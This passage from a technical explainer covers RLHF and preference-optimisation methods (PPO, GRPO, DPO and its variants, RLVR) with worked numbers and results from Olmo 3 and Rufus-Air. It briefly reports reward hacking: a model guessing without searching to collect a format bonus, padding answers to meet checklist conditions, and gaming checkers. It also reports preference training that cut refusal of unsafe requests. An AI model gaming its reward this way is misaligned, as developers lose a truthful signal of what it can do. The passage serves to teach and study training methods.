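If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write answer A, and $\beta$ is 0.1, A's reward falls from 1.8 to 1.73. The log probability ratio for an answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so the program can also subtract the penalty token by token.

The value model lets PPO estimate which words in an answer lower the expected reward. Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 1.0 after "Bread goes stale because it" and only 0.4 after the next word, "dries". Based on this step alone, "dries" has an advantage of −0.6, while the words before it may not have lowered the expected reward. In practice, PPO combines differences over many steps because the value model's individual estimates are unreliable.

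Step 5 needs a safeguard. After the first update, the answers in the batch no longer come from quite the same policy, and large updates based on old answers can ruin the model. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman and colleagues solved this by *clipping*. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. With $A$ for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

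$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. A token that had a probability of 0.50 gives four cases:

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Value of the expression | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.2 (clipped) | no further push |
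| +1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | pushed up |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.8 (clipped) | no further push |
| −1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −1.3 | pushed down |

In the clipped cases, the token's probability has already moved far enough in the right direction, and moving it further would not increase the objective. In the other two cases, it has moved in the wrong direction, perhaps because of an update for other tokens, and PPO still corrects it.

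Clipping discourages large policy changes within each batch, but small changes can still add up over many batches. The KL penalty discourages this cumulative change because it always compares the policy with the same frozen reference model and grows as the two diverge.

### GRPO: the group as the yardstick

The value model is expensive. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it is often as large as the policy, and it has to be trained as well. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO to do without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the expected reward. In the usual version, the advantage of answer $i$ is

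$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The four answers that scored 17, 12, 9 and 2 have a mean score of 10. The squared differences from the mean add up to 118. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of answers, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 6.27.

| Score | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | +7 | 1.12 |
| 12 | +2 | 0.32 |
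| 9 | −1 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −8 | −1.28 |

The policy moves strongly towards the first answer and away from the last, and changes little in response to the other two. All four answers contribute to the update, unlike in rejection sampling. The update uses clipping, as in PPO. GRPO's standard objective, which *EFRame* (2025) writes out in full, includes the KL penalty as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

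An answer's advantage depends on the scores of the other answers in its group. If the policy's answers to this prompt later score 17, 16, 15 and 12, the one scoring 12 gets an advantage of −1.39 rather than 0.32. As the policy improves, an answer therefore needs a higher score to get a positive advantage. GRPO also subtracts the group's mean score, so the reward model's scores don't need to be comparable across prompts.

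GRPO's saving has a price. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so in answer B, GRPO lowers the probability of the harmless "Bread goes stale" along with that of the mistake after it. The average of a small group is also a rough estimate of what to expect, which is why developers sample many answers per prompt. Chang and colleagues used 16 in Rufus-Air's reasoning stage and 64 in its programming stage, though only 5 in the last stage. (For reasoning and programming, they used GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens.)

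The standard objective also averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. Each token in a bad answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in an equally bad answer of 100 tokens, so training discourages rambling too weakly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes this bias to GRPO, along with another that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO is a variant that removes both.

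Shao and colleagues first applied GRPO to mathematics. It raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH test from 46.8% to 51.7%, and on school maths problems from 82.9% to 88.2%, using only part of the instruction-tuning data. DeepSeek later used GRPO for a general chat model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that it brought the model closer to human preferences and improved its test scores, especially where there was little instruction-tuning data.

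### When dividing by the deviation magnifies noise

Suppose the four answers had scored 10.07, 10.02, 9.99 and 9.92. The mean is again 10, but the standard deviation is only 0.0627, and the advantages are the same as before: 1.12, 0.32, −0.16 and −1.28. The policy update is just as strong, even though the reward model scored the answers almost equally.

Dividing by the deviation treats the two groups alike, even though the Bradley–Terry formula gives them very different probabilities. In the original group, the best and worst scores are 15 points apart, so the probability that a person would prefer the best answer to the worst is almost 100%. In the second group, they are 0.15 apart, and the probability is only 54%.

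*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher, not on the size of the difference. Larger groups have the same problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the example of eight answers, where seven have equal scores and one scores higher. The higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 2.47 whether its lead is large or tiny. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a more general result, a lower bound on the error in the estimated update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving the variance therefore doubles the bound if everything else stays the same.

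Chang and colleagues tested the effect of dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation in Rufus-Air's search stage. The judge there gave scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and didn't always give the same answer the same score. With division, a single answer that beat the other 15 in its group by 0.1 received an advantage of 3.75, the same as a single correct answer among 15 complete failures. Chang and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in whether they used this division. On held-out questions, the run without division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 during training, and the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7. The run without division was ahead at every matched test.

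*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found no such benefit in a small experiment that tested variants of GRPO on school maths problems with a 1-billion-parameter model. Removing both the division by the standard deviation and the averaging by length gave final accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard version. These gains were no larger than the difference between repeated runs.

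The type of reward may explain why the results differ. When a program marks answers right or wrong, the gap between a right and a wrong score is always 1. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the standard deviation in a group of eight answers that includes both kinds is then always between 0.35 and 0.54, so dividing by it can't magnify tiny differences. Reward model scores, like those from the search judge, can differ by any amount, and the reward model is also noisy. The case for dropping the division should therefore be stronger in RLHF than in maths training.

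Not dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores also has a drawback, because prompts with widely varying scores then dominate the update. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise. It sets the overall size of the updates but keeps small score differences small relative to large ones.

### Rufus-Air's RLHF stage

Rufus-Air's last stage trained the model against a reward model with GRPO. Chang and colleagues put this stage last because they considered its reward the easiest to game, and a late stage gives the model less time to exploit it. They included the stage because the model's final answers, excluding its reasoning, had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked whether those answers were harmful or incoherent.

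They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers rather than a fixed set. The Qwen3-based version of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. At each step, the policy wrote five answers to each of 768 prompts, 3,840 in total, and the program used them to make two updates. The policy ran on eight machines and the reward model on a ninth.

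Choosing the prompts took several attempts. Chang and colleagues report three choices that failed:

- *All the HH-RLHF prompts.* Training on the unfiltered set noticeably damaged other abilities, above all programming and instruction following.
- *HelpSteer3.* The reward model struggled with its more varied prompts, and instruction following got worse along with scientific reasoning.
- *Instruction-following and agent prompts.* The reward model couldn't judge these answers reliably either.

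They settled on the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that remained after they removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise broken answers. It is not obvious why this filter would help, since training uses only the prompts. Perhaps broken answers tend to go with broken prompts. They report no training result for the third dataset they considered, Arena Human Preference.

To keep answers short, they added a linear length penalty to the reward. It lowers the score of an overlong answer if the score is positive and leaves negative scores unchanged. For example, a penalty of 2 would turn a score of 6 into 4, but an equally long answer with a score of −3 would stay at −3. The penalty therefore depends on where zero falls, which is arbitrary in a Bradley–Terry model. If every score were ten points higher, the penalty would apply to many more answers.

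The released model is the copy saved at iteration 29. If every iteration used new prompts, training had used about 22,000 by then, less than a third of the set. Chang and colleagues don't give the weight of the KL penalty for this stage or say whether they divided by the standard deviation.

They measured the result on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, as a win rate against an early version of GPT-4 with another language model as the judge:

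| | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 | +5.99 |
| Creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 | +14.41 |

Measured by the odds of winning, the improvements on hard prompts and in creative writing are similar. The odds rose from 4.9 to 8.1 on hard prompts, a factor of 1.66, and from 0.63 to 1.13 in creative writing, a factor of 1.79. In percentage points, the gain in creative writing is more than twice as large, but odds allow a fairer comparison because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale.

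After RLHF, OpenAssistant's model did better in comparisons but worse at programming, so it matters whether Rufus-Air got worse at anything else. In the run's own tests, IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. These changes are too small to suggest that instruction following or maths got worse. The tests didn't cover programming, which had got worse in the trial with unfiltered prompts.

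### What the higher win rates can't show

The comparison has no control run. The reward model, the prompts, the length penalty and the extra training all influenced the model, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The length penalty alone might account for some of the gain if the judge preferred shorter answers. To find out, the team would have had to train the same starting model with the length penalty but without the reward model's scores.

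The figures also can't show that reinforcement learning was the right method. Rejection sampling with the same prompts and reward model, or DPO on pairs selected by the reward model, might have done as well. A comparison with best-of-n sampling from the starting model would have shown how much the reward model can improve the answers without further training.

It is also unclear how much of the gain from RLHF came from restoring ability the model had lost in earlier stages. Those stages concentrated on maths, code and tools, and may have made it worse at creative writing. Chang and colleagues give Arena-Hard results only for the start and end of the RLHF stage. Z.ai's assistant is still ahead in creative writing.

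The test also wasn't fully independent of the training. Every five steps, Chang and colleagues checked the reward model's scores for answers to the Arena-Hard prompts. They didn't train on these prompts, and the final win rates came from a different judge, but they don't explain why they chose iteration 29. If the monitored scores influenced the choice, they may have picked an iteration that suited these prompts, which would make the win rates slightly too high. A separate set of prompts, unused until the end, would have avoided this doubt.

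Finally, the stage was also meant to make answers more harmless, which win rates don't measure, and Chang and colleagues report no safety test. They also report no human comparison, so the evidence that the answers became more helpful comes from one AI judge. Skywork's reward model, trained largely on AI labels, may favour some of the same kinds of answer as that judge.

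## Training on preference pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without sampling answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective that PPO also maximises, reward minus a KL penalty. They rearranged that objective into a loss much like the one used to train a reward model.

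### Deriving the loss

As before, the best policy for a given reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for this policy. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction, to find the reward for which a given policy is the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ gives

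$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real model, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the probability of the recorded choice becomes

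$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

This can be checked on the bread question with two possible answers. The rewards were 1.8 for A and 0.3 for B, and with $\beta$ = 1 the best policy raised the probability of A from 33.3% to 69.1% and lowered that of B from 66.7% to 30.9%. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.73 for A and −0.77 for B. Both are 1.07 below the corresponding reward because $\log Z(x)$ is 1.07 for this prompt, so they differ by 1.5, just as the rewards do.

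The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown best policy and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability compared with the reference model:

$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability above, and $-\log\sigma(z)$ equals $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Training therefore minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

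$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,(\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r))}\right)$$

The product $\beta\,(\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r))$ is the *margin*. Its two terms, $\beta\Delta(y_c)$ and $\beta\Delta(y_r)$, act as implicit rewards, so the policy serves as its own reward model. Every update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and pushes harder on pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

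"Direct Preference Optimization" proves that, under mild assumptions, any Bradley–Terry reward can be written as the scaled log of the ratio between a policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, apart from a constant for each prompt. In theory, DPO therefore loses nothing by dropping the reward model. But the data contain only two of the practically endless possible answers to each prompt, and the loss has no term for the others.

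### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Here are two invented outcomes for one pair, with $\beta$ = 0.1. The changes are in each answer's log probability, compared with the reference model.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First case | +5 | −8 | 0.1 × (5 + 8) = 1.3 | 0.24 |
| Second case | −5 | −18 | 0.1 × (−5 + 18) = 1.3 | 0.24 |

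The DPO loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has become 148 times less likely to write the preferred answer. For a 100-token answer, this is an average drop of only about 5% in the probability of each token. Since both answers became less likely, other answers must have become more likely, and the DPO loss does not depend on which ones.

The second case is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on held-out pairs and finds that the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected answers drops sharply. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the drop in the chosen answer's likelihood "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

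To find out where the probability goes, they trained three small models on a single prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. Most of that probability moved to other spellings of the same word, such as lowercase "yes", so the answer's meaning changed little. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

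A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A language model scores a possible next word by multiplying an internal vector for the text so far with an output vector for the word. Suppose the output vectors have two components, one for negation and one for how well the word serves as a plain reply: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). For each unit of movement, the score of "No" changes by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the two words share most of their negation, and what remains after subtracting one from the other points towards "Yes". (Training also changes the output vectors, which this example leaves out.)

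For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the two answers in a pair are in the model's internal representations. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by that score. Training on pairs with more similar answers lowered the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. A measure of how much the wording differed did not predict the effect.

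Their most worrying result is that training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse fewer unsafe requests. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the model on the pairs. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The smaller Gemma 2B's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Adding a term to the loss that rewards imitating the chosen answer prevented the fall. Training only on the 5% of pairs that differed most raised the refusal rate further.

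These experiments used small models in a setting that makes displacement likely, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often harmless, since DPO has improved many assistants. Displacement may even be useful. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, the probability moved well past the chosen answers. That result was absurd for headings, but a student model whose chosen answers are no better than its own can improve only by moving past them.

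A developer who logs only the loss will miss all of this. Logging the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately makes displacement visible, but the developer has to read new answers from the model to tell whether it has done harm.

### Variants of the loss

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can contribute larger changes to the margin. If every token becomes 5% less likely, a 100-token answer loses about 5 and a 400-token answer about 20. Length-normalised DPO divides each sum by the number of tokens, written $|y|$:

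$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\left(\Delta(y_c)/|y_c|\;-\;\Delta(y_r)/|y_r|\right)}\right)$$

Ettinger and colleagues used this version for Olmo 3, with $\beta$ = 5. This value isn't directly comparable to 0.1 because it is divided by the answer's length, which gives 0.01 for a 500-token answer. This version suits data whose answers vary widely in length, but it doesn't remove a preference for length that is already in the labels.

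SimPO (simple preference optimisation, 2024) also averages over tokens, but drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the margin that the chosen answer should have over the rejected one. Leaving out the reference model saves memory and computation, and the loss then compares the probabilities the model uses when it generates text. However, the loss no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point, so training has to rely on a small learning rate and a short run to do this.

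IPO (identity preference optimisation, 2023) addresses overconfidence. Most datasets record one choice per pair, as if the chosen answer would win every time, and the DPO loss always falls as the margin grows. IPO sets a finite target, $1/(2\tau)$, for the difference between the two log ratios and penalises the squared distance from it. The difference is 13 in both cases in the table above. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, so IPO would narrow the gap, while DPO would keep widening it. This makes IPO a reasonable choice for small or noisy datasets. It does not prevent displacement, because the target concerns only the difference. Razin and colleagues observed the same falls with IPO as with DPO.

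KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, 2024) trains on single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. It pushes the implicit reward of good answers above a baseline and that of bad answers below it. The baseline is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. KTO suits the feedback that a running service collects when users click thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer.

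### DPO against PPO on the same data

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO in sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more broadly on the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. They trained it with DPO on five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained reward models on the same pairs and used the prompts from the same data. Before DPO or PPO training, the model averaged 56.8 across six categories of tests.

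| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in programming, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The safety gain comes almost entirely from the Arena votes, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. The reasoning gain also depends heavily on one dataset, Nectar. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to work through a maths problem in steps, which may explain part of the difference.

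The data made a larger difference than the algorithm. With DPO alone, moving from the worst of these datasets to the best added 6.3 points, nine times PPO's average lead. Djuhera and colleagues found a similar spread in 2025 with newer models. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on each of five open datasets with identical DPO settings. Its average over 14 tests rose from 50.1 to 54.0 with Tülu 3's pairs but only to 50.4 with HelpSteer's. The spread reflects differences in the datasets' size as well as their quality.

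PPO can also use a reward model larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, the policy's score on school maths problems rose from 53.0 to 58.0, but its overall average rose by only 0.6.

In 2025, Malik and colleagues trained models with PPO, and most performed about as well as Ai2's DPO version of the same model. This was not a matched comparison, however, because the PPO reward models were trained on different mixtures of data.

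### Does it matter whose answers are in the pairs?

PPO learns from fresh answers by the current policy, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), answers from elsewhere can show a model behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably, and on-policy answers correct the model in the situations it actually gets into.

Rafailov and colleagues intended DPO for pairs of answers sampled from the reference model, which are on-policy at the start of training and become less so as the policy changes. When the pairs come from other models, they advised first training the reference model to imitate the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between it and the data. Many developers now reuse pairs made for another model. For the final stage of training Instella, for example, Liu and colleagues at AMD ran DPO on 0.76 billion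 tokens from the preference mix that Ai2 had assembled for OLMo 2.

On-policy pairs should have an advantage because they contain the model's own mistakes, which may partly explain PPO's lead. But the comparison by Ivison and colleagues can't separate the effect of fresh answers from that of PPO's other additions, such as the reward model. On-policy pairs also have a weakness, because two answers from the same model tend to be alike. The pairs that undid Llama's refusals were on-policy, while Olmo 3 learned well from pairs of answers that came from other models and were chosen to be very different. Neither experiment changed only the source of the answers, so they don't show how much on-policy data helps by itself, but they suggest it can't make up for a lack of contrast.

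### What Olmo 3's trials show

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the chosen answers alone would have been enough. They took a development version of the 7B Think model after SFT and trained it further in two ways, using delta pairs with chosen answers by Qwen3 32B and rejected answers by Qwen3 0.6B:

| Further training | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
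| none | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitating the chosen answers lowered every score, while DPO with the same chosen answers raised the average by 2.6 points, so the useful information was in the contrast with the rejected answers. The drop from imitation is surprising because the model that wrote the chosen answers averages 83.2 on these tests, well above the student. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that those answers were still weaker than the examples the student had already seen in SFT. The gain from DPO was uneven, and DPO hurt instruction following (IFEval) even more than imitation did.

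DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Training therefore helped it solve problems it had been missing altogether, rather than only making its occasional successes more frequent.

For the Instruct model, they compared sources of pairs, again starting from a 7B development version:

| Pairs used for DPO | Average of 9 tests |
|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | 51.9 |
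| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| answers from newer models, judged by GPT | 55.4 |
| the same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| the same, with the worst answer always as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| delta pairs only | 57.6 |
| delta pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Better answers and a better judge did not improve on the older data until the team deliberately made the rejected answers worse. Combining the two kinds of pairs then raised the average by 2.8 points over delta pairs alone, which looks like the biggest later gain. About 70% of that gain comes from one test, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. On the other eight tests, the combination leads by about one point on average.

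More pairs did not always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, stopped rising at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stayed flat or fell with further training, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate. They trained for one epoch, on 150,000 pairs for the 7B Think model and 260,000 for the 7B Instruct model. They used very low learning rates, which for Think was 0.00000008, about a six-hundredth of the rate for SFT. The subject of the prompts did not reliably determine what improved, since adding programming prompts lowered the programming scores.

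The pairs also taught the model to write at length. In a fifth of the delta pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat and multi-turn data behind Olmo 3 Instruct, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered the scores on maths tests after DPO, but the team almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. Reinforcement learning also ran more steadily from the concise model and ended with better results. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens that the 7B model could write during that stage.

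### When each method makes sense

Ettinger and colleagues also compared DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks with mostly checkable answers, starting from the 7B Think model after SFT, which averaged 70.1. DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two methods learned from different data, so the 0.8-point gap between them is weak evidence about which is better. DPO lowered the IFEval score from 77.9 to 75.9, but the reinforcement learning that followed raised it to 82.3, because a program can check whether an answer obeys an instruction. On tests that reinforcement learning did little to improve, such as AlpacaEval, the model that had first been through DPO still scored higher than the one that had not.

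DPO is the natural first choice for a team with limited computing power and a set of pairs that differ clearly in quality. It needs only the policy and the reference model, and the team can compute the reference model's probabilities in a single pass over the data before training. Reinforcement learning has to keep generating answers during training, which took about five times as much computing as the updates in the run for Olmo 3 Think 32B. DPO is also useful when a model has stopped learning from imitation, if much worse answers are available for contrast. It is a poor choice when the two answers in most pairs are nearly equivalent, as in the refusal experiment. In that case, the team should filter the pairs before changing the loss function.

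The extra work of reinforcement learning is easier to justify when the score for a new answer is reliable, as with a program that runs tests, or when the policy has faults that no existing dataset contains. Amazon chose it for the last stage of Rufus-Air so that the reward would apply to the model's own answers. As a compromise, developers can run DPO in rounds, sampling new answers from the latest model and pairing them before each round, as Meta did over six rounds for Llama 3. The pairs then reflect the model's current mistakes, but every new batch has to be judged, so most teams will still need a reward model or an AI judge.

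## Adding tasks with checkable answers and measuring each stage

For some tasks, a program can score answers instead of a judge, by comparing a sum with the known result, running code against tests or counting the words in a reply. Developers call training on such scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that Interconnects traces to the Tülu 3 paper of November 2024. The algorithm is usually GRPO or a variant, as with a reward model, and only the source of the score changes. Many standard benchmarks use the same kinds of program, so a checker can be used for both training and measurement.

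### What a program can and can't check

The RLVR stage of Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts from four areas, and Ettinger and colleagues describe a different check for each. For maths, a program tidies up the final answer and uses an algebra library to check whether it equals the reference answer. For programming, a program runs the code against test cases. For precise instructions, functions check every constraint in the prompt. Programs can't grade general chat, so an AI judge scores those answers from 0 to 1, sometimes using a reference answer.

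Most checkers are all-or-nothing. If a task has $K$ conditions, and $c_k(y)$ is 1 when answer $y$ meets condition $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=c_1(y)\,c_2(y)\cdots c_K(y)$$

Suppose the bread question also required the answer to be exactly two sentences long and to use the word "moisture". Answer B ("Bread goes stale because it dries out. The fridge holds the moisture in, so bread keeps longer there.") meets both requirements and earns 1. Answer A is correct about bread but never mentions moisture, so it earns 0. The program checks only these requirements, not whether the answer is true. Similarly, a maths checker accepts a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

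Within those limits, a program that checks answers takes little computing power, and flattery is unlikely to raise the score it gives, so developers can train against it for a long time. Ettinger and colleagues first stopped training Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. They stopped for lack of computing power while scores were still improving. But on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, the score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

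This is why recipes keep a learned or judged reward alongside the programs. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B model only on precise instructions, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. When they trained it on a mix of all four areas, it did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score. The mixed run earned lower training rewards in each area than runs devoted to that area, but did no worse on the tests. Some of the extra reward in the narrow runs probably came from habits that only helped the model satisfy the checker.

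In Rufus-Air's search stage, Chang and colleagues at first gave the model a small bonus for putting its final answer in the required format. The model learned to earn it by guessing without searching, so they removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. A model can still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, so they read samples to check for this.

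The choice of conditions also affects answer length. For instruction following, Chang and colleagues listed only what an answer must do. When they added desirable extras, bringing the total to around ten conditions per prompt, the model wrote long, redundant answers to satisfy as many as possible. With only the necessary conditions, its final answers became shorter during training.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

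A group of answers that all pass or all fail teaches GRPO nothing, because every answer equals the group's average. If the model solves a task with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

| Chance of solving the task | Mixed groups, 16 answers | Mixed groups, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
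| 95% | 56% | 96% |

Developers therefore remove tasks that are too easy, and often those that look impossible. For the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues had the starting model try each task eight times and dropped those it solved more than five times. Chang and colleagues dropped reasoning tasks that the model solved more than 80% of the time or never solved. They repeated the selection during training to add tasks that had been too hard for the model earlier.

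They treated programming differently and kept problems that the model had failed in all four trial attempts. With 64 answers per problem in that stage, even a problem with a 1% success rate produces a mix of right and wrong answers almost half the time. Four attempts also don't reliably remove easy problems. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a 34% chance of being failed at least once, which would keep it in the set.

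A hard task may also be broken, with a wrong reference answer or faulty tests. Chang and colleagues kept reasoning and programming tasks only if GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, could earn a reward on them. This removes many broken tasks, but also sound ones that are too hard for the model.

The filters can remove most of a dataset. For the search stage, Chang and colleagues started with 36,614 questions and removed about a quarter because the model could answer them without searching. They then kept only the questions that the model solved in one to three of eight attempts with the search tools, which left about 2,200.

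### Preferences before or after checkable tasks

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use the order SFT, DPO, RLVR. In Ettinger and colleagues' trial, the 7B model did better with DPO before reinforcement learning than without it. DPO also widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. The researchers report no run with DPO after RLVR, so the trial supports including DPO but provides little evidence about where it should go.

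Rufus-Air has eight stages: SFT, reasoning, programming, instruction following, general tool use, software work, web search and RLHF. Chang and colleagues moved from basic skills to advanced ones, and from rewards that are hard to game to ones that are easy to game, so RLHF comes last. Instruction following is an exception, because it comes early even though an AI judge scores some of its conditions. Chang and colleagues argue that the model already came close to following instructions, which left little to gain by fooling the judge, and they saw no serious gaming.

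Chang and colleagues base most of this order on experience. They say it worked but don't claim it is the best. The only comparison they mention is between two neighbouring skills. Instruction-following training helped more after the reasoning stage than directly after SFT, though they give no scores. They attribute this to the model having to reason about complicated constraints before it can satisfy them.

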